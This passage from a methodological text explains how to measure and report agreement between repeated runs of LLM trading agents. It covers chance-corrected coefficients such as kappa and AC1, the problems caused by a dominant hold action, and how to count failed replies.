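The choice of label also affects agreement. In all 180 runs with the consultative chair, the autocratic chair or no persona, the chair intended surgery, whether sooner or later. If Bai and colleagues had recorded only whether surgery was planned, agreement would have been 100% in all three conditions, and the agreement expected by chance would also have been 100%.

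### When the dominant action is right

An agent that holds on most days may be right to do so. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) checked 9,101 buys and sells by language models against the market over the next five trading days, and half came out ahead. The stocks that the agents sold later beat a fund tracking the S&P 500 by 0.32% on average, so those sales did worse than doing nothing. This suggests that trading less would have cost the agents little, though it doesn't show that their holds were correct.

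In the study by Jia and colleagues, the dominant recommendation, "scale in", meant keeping 5% of the portfolio in cash. In a simulation of March to August 2026, a rule that always kept 5% in cash returned 59.0%, compared with 58.7% when the model's recommendation set the amount. The dominant action was therefore reasonable, but it didn't require a model.

A dominant hold can also be a considered response to the cases in a test. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models two unconfirmed news items, an AP tweet and a report about the Pentagon. One model, Luna, held in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. Luna sold the whole position every time the news came in a press release, so it wasn't holding out of habit. The other two models sold in at least 90% of decisions on the unconfirmed items. Each model would score well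 on raw agreement across its own decisions, even though the models disagreed about what to do.

Chance agreement is therefore a baseline, not a count of accidental matches. An agent that examines the market every day and correctly decides to hold on 180 of 200 days has the same chance agreement as one that holds equally often without looking. Subtracting the baseline removes the same amount of agreement from both agents' scores.

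Some researchers report raw agreement for this reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which uses language models to judge whether replies are safe, reports it alongside chance-corrected scores. The paper notes that corrected scores can be low or unstable when nearly every label is the same, even if the judges almost always agree.

Vanbelle and colleagues separate agreement, which is how close repeated assessments are to each other, from reliability, which is how well an assessment distinguishes between patients. When patients are very similar, raw agreement can be 85% while kappa is near zero. In trading, agreement corresponds to whether a second run would choose the same action, and reliability corresponds to whether the agent can tell a day for trading from a day for holding.

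A raw agreement score of 86% supports the claim that another run in the same setting, on similar days, would choose the same action on about 86% of days. That is useful to an auditor who wants to reproduce a decision log, or to a user who will run the agent only once. The score doesn't show that the agent would repeat its trades. In the example, each run traded on 20 days, but the two runs made the same trade on only 5 days.

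The condition about similar days matters because the share of holds can change quickly with the news. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave agents in simulated markets two versions of the same layoff announcement. Agents using Mistral 7B traded at 14.0% of opportunities when the text was purely factual and at 74.7% when it also explained the layoffs, so their share of holds fell from 86% to about 25%. A high agreement score from the first version could come almost entirely from holds and would be a poor guide to how consistently the agents respond to the second.

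## Correcting agreement for chance

The two runs of the hypothetical trading agent matched on 86% of days, compared with 81.5% by chance. A chance-corrected coefficient combines these figures into one score:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the agreement between runs exceeded chance, and the denominator is how far it could have exceeded chance. For the trading agent, the score is 0.045/0.185, or 0.24. Perfect agreement scores 1, agreement at the chance level scores 0, and agreement below that level scores less than 0.

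For repeated runs of one setting, the score also estimates the share of variation in an agent's actions that is due to differences between days. Here that share is about a quarter, and the rest is due to differences between runs on the same day.

### How each coefficient defines chance

The common coefficients all fit this formula, but they define chance agreement differently. The table applies six of them to the 200-day example.

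| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Chance agreement | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cohen's kappa | Each run draws actions at its own frequencies | 81.5% | 0.243 |
| Scott's pi | Both runs draw at their average frequencies | 81.5% | 0.243 |
| Fleiss' kappa | As Scott's pi, for any number of runs | 81.5% | 0.243 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two different decisions come from the pool of all decisions | 81.5% | 0.245 |
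| Bennett's S | Every available action is equally likely | 33.3% | 0.790 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Runs guess on some decisions only, with equal odds for each action | 9.3% | 0.846 |

The first four are nearly equal because both runs have the same frequencies. Alpha is slightly higher because it never pairs a decision with itself, which matters only when there are few decisions.

With two labels, Bennett's S is simply 2 × agreement − 1, and many papers call it PABAK, for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa".

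AC1 comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, who offers it as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa. It estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the actions are spread. If all actions are equally common, any decision might be a guess. If one action dominates, few are. With q available actions,

chance agreement = Σ_a p_a(1 − p_a) / (q − 1)

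which is (0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.0475)/2 = 0.0925 for the trading agent. Frequent holds therefore raise chance agreement in kappa and lower it in AC1.

So 0.24 and 0.85 can both be correct for the same 200 days. Kappa compares the agent with one that holds just as often but ignores the day. S compares it with one that buys, holds and sells equally often, which this agent doesn't do. S also depends on the number of available actions. Adding a fourth action that the agent never uses, such as selling short, would raise S from 0.79 to 0.81 even though the agent's decisions would be the same.

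### Interchangeable runs and distinct settings

Repeated runs of one setting are interchangeable, since it doesn't matter which is labeled first. Scott's pi suits two such runs, and Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha suits three or more. Alpha also handles missing decisions, so if one run crashes partway through, it can still be calculated from the pairs of decisions that exist.

Cohen's kappa suits comparisons between two distinct settings, such as two prompts. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa* that Cohen allows the two raters to have different category frequencies, while Scott assumes they have the same frequencies.

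This makes Cohen's kappa penalize differences in frequency less than Scott's pi does. Suppose a cautious prompt makes an agent hold on 90% of days and a bold prompt makes it hold on 50%, with buys and sells equally common under each. Whenever the cautious version trades, the bold one makes the same trade. The two match on 60% of days, which is the most their frequencies allow. Cohen's kappa is 0.24 and Scott's pi is 0.14. A researcher who uses Cohen's kappa should therefore also report how often the agent chose each action under each setting.

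Weighted versions of kappa and alpha treat some disagreements as worse than others. In the 200-day example, the runs made opposite trades on two days, while chance would produce one such day. If a disagreement between buy and sell counts twice as much as one between a trade and a hold, kappa falls from 0.24 to 0.21. Weighting can also raise the score. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), two raters scored models on several scales. On the scale with the most disagreements, their scores never differed by more than one level, and the weighted kappa was 0.91.

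### High agreement with low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in a pair of 1990 papers titled *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. The first, which *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) quotes, is that a large chance agreement can turn a high raw agreement into a low kappa. The second, which *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* notes, is that kappa can be higher when two raters' frequencies are skewed differently than when they are skewed alike. This happens because different frequencies lower Cohen's chance agreement, as the cautious and bold prompts show.

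*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* illustrates the first paradox with two examples in which two rheumatologists judge whether a disease has progressed in 46 patients. They agree on 38 patients in both examples, but kappa falls from 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of patients on average to between 0.45 and 0.47 when they see it in 80%.

The effect can be much larger for trading agents. In the next table, raw agreement stays at 86% and only the share of holds changes, with buys and sells equally common.

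| Share of holds | Chance agreement (kappa) | Kappa | S | AC1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 53.5% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 93% | 86.7% | −0.06 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

In the last row, each run trades on 14 of 200 days, and the two never trade on the same day. A kappa near zero describes this fairly, because kappa measures how well the runs single out the same days. The result is paradoxical only if kappa is read as a measure of how often the runs match.

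### Three models that almost always buy

Kappa isn't always low when models agree on one dominant action. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily buy and sell calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. (This is not the Zhang who led the Bitcoin study.) In calm markets, all three models gave a call with a known outcome on 100 occasions. They all said "buy" on 97 of these, all said "sell" on one, and split on two. Cohen's kappa, averaged over the three pairs of models, was 0.66.

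The published figures imply that Claude and Gemini always made the same decision, and that only DeepSeek sold in the two cases where the models split. Kappa is therefore 1 between Claude and Gemini and 0.49 between DeepSeek and either of them.

The score is this high only because of the one unanimous sell. If all three outputs had been "buy" that day, every pair would have matched just as often, but kappa would have been 0 for both pairs with DeepSeek. It would have been undefined for Claude and Gemini, because neither model would ever have output "sell". After a market fall, kappa was 0.86, but that figure depends on two unanimous sells in 61 calls. Neither score is good evidence that the models would agree on the next sell.

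Kappa also changes if a researcher relabels the same calls as "right" or "wrong". With only two possible calls, two models match exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so DeepSeek and Claude still agree on 98%. But the new labels are much more balanced, with 62% of calls right, so chance agreement drops from 96% to about 53% and kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.96. Zhang likewise reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two models' errors, and finds that a majority vote of the three models was about as accurate as one model alone.

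When one option dominates, a single decision can change kappa sharply. If two runs each buy once in 200 days and hold otherwise, kappa is 1 when they buy on the same day and −0.005 when they don't, while raw agreement only falls from 100% to 99%. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that strong skew typically gives kappa a large standard error.

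If one run never trades, Cohen's kappa is exactly 0, however often the other one trades, because observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other run's share of holds. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason, on sets where one annotator gave every item the same label.

If both runs always hold, the formula gives 0/0. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* reports a kappa of 0.00 for two scales. The raters agreed on 13 of 14 models on the first scale and on all 14 on the second. The formula can give zero for the first scale but not for the second, because perfect agreement gives either 1 or an undefined value. The second zero is presumably a placeholder. A researcher should write "undefined" in such cases, since a reader will take a zero to mean that agreement was no better than chance.

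### Scores just below zero

Kappa is negative only if the raters matched less often than expected by chance. Skew makes it sensitive to a few cases. When a label is so rare that less than one match on it is expected by chance, a negative kappa means the raters never gave it to the same item. Papers often attribute a kappa slightly below zero to skew alone. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives this explanation for language models and people who looked for rare violations by coding agents, although it also finds that the disagreements were mostly in runs with very long logs.

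*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) used a language model to label the steps in records of AI agents doing research, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and the links between steps. Three experts then marked these labels as correct or incorrect in 25 records. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of labels on average, but the average kappa was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to skew and prefer PABAK, which was 0.853.

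With two labels, PABAK is calculated from the raw agreement alone (2 × 0.926 − 1), so it adds no information. It confirms that disagreements were rare but can't show whether the experts recognized the same bad labels. The published figures suggest that they often didn't, since the first expert rejected 39 of about 540 step labels and the second rejected 4, with none in common.

That is weak evidence against the experts, since chance would produce only 0.3 shared rejections. The third expert rejected only three step labels, and the first expert rejected all three as well. Kappa for those two was only 0.20 because the first expert was much stricter. The low average therefore reflects differences in strictness and the small number of rejected labels, neither of which is visible in PABAK.

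*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports an even lower kappa for three language models that judged whether another model's replies had failed a test. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of replies, but kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. Khandelwal explains this by noting that the judges marked 90% to 97% of replies as failures, so they would often have agreed by chance.

The paper describes 45 test prompts, but these figures fit only its 30-prompt pilot. One judge passed one reply and the other two passed three each. The agreement rates imply that no two judges passed the same reply.

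How the system collects replies probably explains much of this. It keeps modifying a prompt until it confirms a failure, and the analysis uses one set of verdicts per prompt. If all three judges pass a reply, the system tries again, so that agreement never enters the calculation. The paper's counts show 46 attempts and 30 confirmed failures. If all three judges passed the other 16 replies, including them would raise kappa for the first pair of judges from −0.05 to 0.82. The judges may have split on some of those replies, so the true figure could be lower. Either way, the published kappa covers only replies that the system had classified as failures, so it is weak evidence of how well the judges agree in general. Erdmann and colleagues list such nonrandom sampling among the common errors in agreement studies.

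Khandelwal recommends reporting disagreement by type of task, which is more informative here. The judges split on five instruction-following prompts and on no reasoning prompts. (The paper gives the first rate as 33%, but five of the ten pilot prompts would be 50%.)

### The dispute over adjusting for prevalence

There is a good case for measures such as S, PABAK and AC1, because kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the agent. The same agent could get a lower kappa in a year with mostly quiet days than in a year with more busy ones, even if it handles each kind of day the same way in both years. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) argues that this sensitivity makes pi and kappa unstable and hard to interpret.

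*Measuring agreement among several raters* reports Gwet's objection that kappa calculates chance agreement from all ratings, although raters don't make all of them by chance. An agent's decisions to hold therefore raise the calculated chance agreement even when they are deliberate.

The adjusted measures are also steadier. When two runs each buy once in 200 days, S and AC1 stay at about 0.99 even if the purchases fall on different days.

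The main objection to this steadiness is that it brings back the inflation that chance correction should remove. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) prefers AC1 to kappa partly because it "remains close to the percentage of agreement". *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also finds that AC1 is close to raw agreement when all the agreement is on one label. But if raw agreement is misleading because one label dominates, a score close to it is misleading too.

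*Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter, describes two radiologists who read the same 200 scans. Each calls five scans abnormal, with no overlap between the two sets. They agree on 95% of scans, with a kappa of −0.03, a PABAK of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.95.

The random trading agent, which ignores the market, shows the problem even more clearly. Its expected kappa is about 0, but its S is 0.72 and its AC1 is 0.80. A reader who saw only S and AC1 would think the agent made consistent decisions.

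AC1 treats guessing as a choice with equal odds for every action. This is hard to defend for language models, because sampling draws from the model's own probabilities, which may strongly favor one action. Kappa's baseline doesn't realistically model how an agent decides either, but it is a useful comparison for judging whether the agent trades on particular days for a reason.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether peer-review comments from human and AI reviewers were correct.

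| Comments by | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

AC1 barely differs between the two sets. But if both scientists in a pair rejected comments at similar rates, the figures imply that they both rejected about 2% of the human comments and disagreed on 15%, compared with about 7% and 12% for the AI comments. The scientists were much better at picking out the same wrong comments when an AI had written them, and only kappa shows this clearly.

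The paper labels its coefficients using Landis and Koch's widely used scale, on which 0.12 is "slight" agreement and 0.81 is "almost perfect". Both labels describe the same ratings of the same human comments. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their cutoffs, which make little sense for coefficients with such different baselines.

The choice of coefficient can change which model looks more consistent. Assuming equal numbers of buys and sells, the pairwise agreement implied for the Bitcoin agents at temperature zero gives claude-sonnet-4.5 a kappa of roughly 0 to 0.15 and grok-4.1-fast one of 0.2 to 0.3. The order reverses on AC1, where Claude scores about 0.50 to 0.56 and Grok 0.39 to 0.43.

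For agents with a dominant action, kappa or a closely related coefficient is therefore the better single measure, provided the sample contains enough rare actions to estimate it reliably. If it doesn't, AC1 gives a more stable value but no more information about those actions.

### Checking how a study set its baseline

A paper may compare agreement with chance without naming a coefficient, so readers have to find out how the chance baseline was calculated. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* calculated its baseline of 93.0% from the observed frequency of each type of failure. The resulting kappa is 0.29, which the paper calls more honest than the raw agreement of 95.1%.

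In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used a much lower baseline. They simulated groups of 16 Gemini agents that met in pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and the pair earned points if their letters matched. To see whether other models would make the same choices, they gave 240 recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Claude matched Gemini's original choice in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. They compared these rates with 10%, the agreement expected by chance if all ten letters are equally likely, as Bennett's S assumes.

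That assumption holds at the start of a game. In 2,000 trials without history, Gemini chose the ten letters about equally often. But the 240 histories came from rounds 100 to 200, and by about round 200 the typical group was using three letters or fewer. The prompt listed the agent's latest interactions, which indicated the letters still in use. Two models that picked at random from the same three letters would match a third of the time.

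Using the overall frequencies of the letters, as kappa does, might not fix this. If each group contains only two or three letters but these differ between groups, all ten could still be about equally common across the whole sample. The baseline has to reflect the options that were plausible in each history.

A better baseline wouldn't change the score much here. Claude's corrected agreement is 0.95 with a baseline of 10%, 0.93 with 33% and 0.91 with 50%. The models agreed far more often than chance would predict, but they may have shared only an obvious rule, such as choosing the letter that partners had used most often lately. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that such a rule predicted Gemini's choices well. Measuring how often the same rule matches the choices of Claude and GPT-4o-mini would be a more demanding test than comparing them with random letters.

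### What to report

No single coefficient lets a reader reconstruct what happened, so a study should give four things together:

- the raw agreement;
- the chance agreement, and how the researcher calculated it;
- the frequency of each action, separately for each setting;
- one coefficient, by name.

The researcher should choose the coefficient before seeing the results, because different coefficients give values from 0.24 to 0.85 in the 200-day example alone. The term "chance-corrected agreement" doesn't identify a specific coefficient, and neither does "kappa" when there are more than two runs.

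A full report for the trading agent fits in two sentences: "Two runs of the same setting matched on 86% of 200 days, compared with 81.5% expected from their pooled action frequencies (Scott's pi = 0.24). Each run held on 90% of days, bought on 5% and sold on 5%." With only two runs, printing the full table of counts is even better, because readers can use it to calculate any other coefficient.

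## Measuring agreement on the decisions that are not holds

The trading agent's kappa of 0.24 covers all 200 days, most of which are holds. A researcher who mainly cares about the trades can score them separately. The first step is to check which holds the model chose, because software often records a hold when the model gives no usable answer.

### Holds that the model didn't choose

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) tested six language models as portfolio managers on 18 trading days in June and July 2026, using a broker's practice account. In "structured" mode, each model filled six fixed roles in an investment committee, and in "autonomous" mode, it was a single agent that decided which tools to use and when.

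Only two models appeared to hold, and only in autonomous mode. Gemini-3.5-flash did so on 9 days and minimax-m3 on 8, but neither had decided to hold. Gemini ran out of tool-use turns before submitting a portfolio. On one of those days, it had already made a full plan based on ten stocks with strong recent gains. Minimax sent replies in an invalid format, with an empty value where the software required a list. In both cases, the software kept the existing portfolio.

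Qu and Chen then changed the software so that it repaired this kind of format error and asked the model again after a failed reply. All 17 holds came in the 12 days before the change, and none came in the 6 days after it. This is good evidence that the holds came from failures rather than caution, although several things changed at once and there was no control group.

The failures also made the two models look alike. Qu and Chen's dates and totals are enough to reconstruct the first 12 days:

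| | Minimax traded | Minimax "held" |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Gemini traded** | 2 | 1 |
| **Gemini "held"** | 2 | 7 |

On 9 of the 12 days, the models agreed on whether to trade, and on 7 of those 9 days both had failed. Only one model held on three days in the second week, and the totals imply that both held on four other days after the first week. Qu and Chen's statement that the two models held on different days after the first week is therefore true of only those three days.

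Repeated runs of one model could share failures even more often. When Qu and Chen reran a failed round with the original software, it failed again.

The default can also be something other than a hold. In a separate full-year simulation, Qu and Chen's software defaulted to an optimizer's portfolio in about 16% of rounds for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Allowing more retries cut this to almost zero, but in structured mode the model still failed at least once in about 10 of 26 rounds. A log of final decisions would not show those failures.

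The same default label can also have different effects. *Herculean* replays any step without a submission as a hold in both its trading and its hedging tasks. In the trading task, a hold means having no position that day, so a missing answer takes the agent out of the market. In the hedging task, a hold keeps the current positions open.

In its auditing task, *Herculean* instead counts an invalid submission as a separate type of error. With one combination of agent software and model, 59% of audits ended in an invalid submission. If the software had given all of these the same default answer, two runs failing independently at that rate would have agreed on that answer in 35% of audits.

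In the simulated markets of Li and Bandyopadhyay, the software could also turn a readable reply into a hold if the order was invalid or for zero shares. They found no parsing failures in 115,500 decisions, but this doesn't rule out holds created this way. To tell chosen holds from defaults, a researcher needs a log of the original reply, the number of attempts, the reason for any fallback and the final action.

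### How to count failed replies

Suppose a trading agent runs twice over the same 100 days, and long news reports sometimes make its replies exceed a length limit. Both replies are usable on 60 days, and the two runs choose the same action on 36 of them. Both replies fail on 30 days. On the remaining 10 days only one reply fails, and on 4 of those the other run chooses to hold.

| Treatment of failures | Matching days | Days counted | Agreement |
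|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Record them as holds | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Give them their own label | 66 | 100 | 66% |
| Exclude days with a failure | 36 | 60 | 60% |
| Count them as disagreement | 36 | 100 | 36% |

Recording failures as holds raises agreement by ten points compared with days when both replies were usable. Chance correction doesn't solve this, because the failures tend to fall on the same days in both runs and so look like a consistent pattern.

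Excluding failures is the best way to measure how consistent the model's decisions are when it makes them, but failures may be more common on difficult days. If long news reports cause the failures, the remaining 60 days are mostly days with little news, and agreement on those days may be unusually high.

Giving failures a separate label keeps them visible, but two failures still count as a match. Counting them this way is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the same inputs always fail. It is misleading as a measure of consistent trading decisions.

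When failures count as disagreement, the score measures how often two runs both give a usable answer and choose the same action, which here is 36% of days. But a low score could come from unstable decisions or from a formatting problem, and these have different remedies.

If the deployed system holds after a failure, the 70% correctly describes how often two copies of the system would take the same action, but it doesn't describe the model's decisions. A researcher can serve both purposes by reporting the agreement with failures excluded, along with the number of days on which one run failed and the number on which both did.

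### Two scores for active days

In the 200-day example, assume that the model chose all its holds. At least one run traded on 33 days, which are the active steps. The runs made the same trade on 5 of them, so agreement on active days is

5 / 33 = 15%

Another version divides by the number of trades instead of the number of days. Each run made 20 trades, and 5 trades in each run have a match in the other, which gives

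2 × 5 / 40 = 25%

The second score is easier to interpret. If one run makes a trade, there is a 25% chance that the other run makes the same trade that day. The corresponding figure for holds is 167 out of 180, or 93%. Weighting the two figures by how often each run trades and holds gives back the raw agreement:

0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 93% = 86%

The trades contribute only 2.5 points of the 86%.

With more than two runs, a researcher should leave out every pair in which both runs held, even on an active step, where at least one run traded. Suppose that on one day four of five runs hold and one buys. Six of the ten pairs match because both runs held, so averaging over all ten pairs gives 60% agreement, even though no two runs made the same trade.

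If k runs make a decision at each step, h of them hold and n_a choose trade a, the two scores become

agreement per active pair = Σ_t Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) ÷ Σ_t [k(k − 1) − h(h − 1)]

agreement per trade = Σ_t Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) ÷ Σ_t (k − 1) Σ_a n_a

where the sums over a leave out holds. On a day when three runs hold and two buy, the first score is 1/7 and the second is 1/4.

Neither score corrects for chance. Two runs that each traded on 10% of days at random, with equal numbers of buys and sells, would score about 3% per active day and 5% per trade. If they traded on half of all days, they would score 17% and 25%, as high as the agent's scores in the example. A comparison of active-day scores between agents that trade at different rates should therefore include each agent's chance level.

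Holds aren't always the most common action. In *Herculean*'s trading task, they made up between 26.5% and 33.7% of actions, depending on the agent software. Excluding holds there would remove a minority of decisions and might leave in a more common action, such as buying.

### Lessons from observing behavior

Researchers who observe behavior have long had to deal with periods in which nothing happens. In *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency*, two observers watched videos for self-injury and divided each two-minute trial into 10-second intervals. They agreed on 93% of intervals, counting those in which both saw self-injury and those in which neither did.

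A pooled score like this can hide complete disagreement about the behavior itself. Each trial has 12 intervals. If two observers each record self-injury once, but in different intervals, they still agree on 10 of the 12, or 83%. Scoring occurrence and nonoccurrence separately shows that they never agree on when the behavior occurred, even though they mostly agree on when it didn't.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which covers tasks where an item can have several labels, recommends looking at positive and negative agreement separately for each label. Its example is the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which they see, but they will all agree that there is no horse. Adding more irrelevant animals to the list of labels raises overall agreement without making anyone more consistent about rabbits and ducks.

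*Multi-Label Agreement* points out that agreement on absence can still matter, because confirming that something is absent is an important part of some tasks. An investor who pays for each trade also benefits from an agent that reliably holds when there is no reason to trade, so the 93% agreement on holds belongs in the report next to the 25% on trades.

The researcher also has to apply an overlap score to the right category. For the same two runs, the Jaccard similarity of their hold days is 167/193, or 87%, but much of that overlap occurs because holds are common.

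### Whether to trade and which way

Agreement on trades depends on two decisions, whether to trade that day and whether to buy or sell. In the 200-day example, both runs traded on 7 of the 33 active days (21%), and they traded in the same direction on 5 of those 7 days (71%). Multiplying these percentages gives the 15% agreement on active days.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about when to trade. The 71% is higher, but it comes from only seven days. Two runs that picked directions by coin toss would match on at least five of seven days 23% of the time.

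Splitting the decision this way gives a very different result in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets. They told five agents from each of three model families that a company would issue new shares, and repeated this in 30 markets, which gave 150 decisions per family. They ran the whole set four times with the same announcement.

| Set of runs | Mistral: buys | Mistral: sells | Mistral: holds | Qwen: buys | Qwen: sells | Qwen: holds |
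|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 41 | 0 | 109 | 0 | 65 | 85 |
| Second | 36 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 68 | 82 |
| Third | 41 | 0 | 109 | 0 | 68 | 82 |
| Fourth | 40 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 66 | 84 |

When they did not hold, agents using Mistral always bought and agents using Qwen always sold, while agents using Llama, the third family, did both. Mistral and Qwen agents held in more than half of their decisions. At the rates in the first set, independent decisions by a Mistral agent and a Qwen agent would both be holds about 41% of the time, and these shared holds would account for all of their raw agreement.

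Li and Bandyopadhyay avoided this by comparing two agents only in rounds when both traded. Around the announcement in the first set, they found 91 eligible pairs of one Mistral agent and one Qwen agent, and none agreed.

The agents' instructions affected whether they traded. In the first set, Mistral agents told to preserve capital traded on the announcement in none of 51 opportunities, while those told to trade opportunistically did so in 26 of 41. When Mistral agents traded, they always bought. A single agreement score would mix whether the agents traded, which varied with their instructions, with the direction of their trades, which was much more stable.

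### Few trades and selective trading

Scores for active steps often depend on a few events. If one more trade in the 200-day example had matched, the score would have been 6/32, or 19%. If one fewer had matched, it would have been 4/34, or 12%.

Chance-corrected scores have the same weakness. *Exposía* (2026) reports it in the grading of academic writing, for criteria on which graders rarely deduct points.

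Direction can be even harder to judge when trades are rare. When Li and Bandyopadhyay removed the interpretation from the share announcement, leaving only the facts, Qwen agents traded twice in 150 decisions. Both trades were buys, whereas all 66 trades under the original wording were sells. Li and Bandyopadhyay note that two trades are too few to establish a reversal.

If neither run trades, both active-day scores are 0/0, and a researcher should report them as undefined. Reporting 100% would reward an agent for never trading, while reporting 0% would suggest that its runs made different trades.

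A more serious problem is that the runs determine which steps count. Suppose a cautious agent trades only on ten days with obvious opportunities and makes the same trades in every run. Its agreement on active days is 100%. A second agent makes the same ten trades, but each of its two runs also trades on 20 doubtful days, with no overlap between them. That makes 50 active days, so its score is 10/50, or 20%. The two agents are equally consistent on the obvious days, so the difference comes entirely from days on which the cautious agent held.

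Barton and colleagues include this problem in a list of rules for research on trading agents. They treat a result as descriptive only if it is restricted to trades that agents chose to make. In one analysis, dropping this restriction expanded the sample from 916 positions to 104,780 hours of market data.

Excluding holds can also hide the reasons agents gave for holding. Every Mistral trade on the share announcement was a buy, but Li and Bandyopadhyay found pessimistic reasons in seven of ten sampled Mistral holds. Only one person classified the reasons, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision. Even so, agreement among the buyers is poor evidence of how the other agents would have traded.

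The best solution is to choose the days without looking at the runs being compared. For example, a researcher could use all days with an earnings report or a large overnight price change. Another option is to run the agent ten times, use the first five runs to find days on which it sometimes trades, and calculate agreement only from the other five. The second method still favors days on which this agent is more likely to trade, but the trades being compared no longer affect which days are included.

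### Trades one day apart

If one run buys on Tuesday and another buys on Wednesday, exact matching counts two active days and no agreement. The two decisions are almost the same for a long-term investor, but they may not be for someone trading on a news report that is out of date by Wednesday.

Matching within a time window allows for small delays:

1. Choose the longest acceptable delay before looking at the results.
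2. Pair each trade with a trade in the same direction in the other run, if there is one within that delay.
3. Use each trade in only one pair, and make as many pairs as possible.
4. Divide the number of paired trades in both runs by the total number of trades.

Suppose that in the 200-day example, four more trades in each run match a trade made one day earlier or later in the other run. Counting these matches raises the number of pairs from five to nine, and agreement per trade from 25% to 2 × 9/40 = 45%.

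Some of that increase would happen by chance. If two runs each buy on 5% of days and sell on 5% at random, a one-day window raises expected agreement per trade from 5% to about 13%, and a five-day window raises it to more than a third. A researcher can estimate this baseline by moving one run's trades to random dates many times and repeating the matching each time.

In some of their analyses, Li and Bandyopadhyay used a simpler rule, recording only the direction of each agent's first trade in the announcement round or the two rounds after it. This rule counts two agents as agreeing if one buys immediately and the other buys two rounds later. It ignores everything after the first trade, so an agent that buys and then quickly sells still counts as a buyer. Li and Bandyopadhyay warn against combining these results with those from exact matching.

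A window doesn't help once the runs' holdings have diverged, because their later decisions are no longer comparable.

### Giving larger trades more weight

The active-day scores so far give every trade the same weight, whether it moves 1% of the portfolio or all of it. Suppose that in the 200-day example, the five matching trades each involve 1% of the portfolio and the trades on the other 28 active days involve 10%. Weighted by size, agreement is

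(5 × 1) / (5 × 1 + 28 × 10) = 5/285 = 2%

If the matching trades are the large ones and the rest are small, agreement is 50/78, or 64%. Unweighted agreement is 15% in both cases.

A few decisions can account for most of the losses. Barton and colleagues studied a platform where forced liquidations, in which the exchange closes a losing position, made up 3.2% of 6,400 closed positions but 74% of gross losses. If the agents' decisions to open those positions weren't repeatable, an unweighted agreement score would barely drop.

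Counting orders and counting shares can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a group of agents tried to buy more or sell more. In one of Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments, agents read announcements that included one favorable and one unfavorable comment. They submitted an average of 1.38 sell orders and 1.31 buy orders per market, but their buy orders were larger, so on average they tried to buy about 3.9 shares and sell only 3.1.

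Two runs may also trade in the same direction but in different amounts. Dividing the smaller order by the larger can measure how closely they agree, so that orders for 100 and 500 shares score 0.2. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* applies this ratio to durations that two observers recorded in 10-second intervals, and averages the scores over all intervals. When both observers recorded zero, the ratio was undefined, so the study counted the interval as full agreement.

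That rule can greatly inflate the average. Suppose both observers record nothing in the first eight of ten intervals. In the ninth, one records 5 seconds and the other 10, and in the tenth, one records 4 seconds and the other nothing. The average score is (8 + 0.5 + 0)/10, or 85%. Dividing the sum of the smaller durations by the sum of the larger ones gives 5/14, or 36%, because intervals in which neither observer recorded anything don't affect this calculation.

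For trading, the same calculation can use order sizes, counting opposite trades as no overlap. The weights should come from something known when the decision is made, such as the order size or the amount borrowed. If a researcher weights by the eventual profit or loss, one unexpected price jump could determine the whole score.

### Taking away the option to hold

Researchers can also study agreement on decisions other than holds by removing holding from the options, as Barton and colleagues did in their replay. Over three repeats, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and the two Qwen 3.7 models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%.

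This removes the selection problem, because every situation counts whether or not the model would normally have traded.

But forcing a model to trade changes the task. A model that finds none of the assets attractive might choose to stay out in all three repeats, which is perfectly consistent. Without that option, it has to pick one of several unattractive trades, and it may pick a different one each time. The 35% and the 90% to 95% may therefore overstate how often these models would change the trades they make when they are free to stay out.

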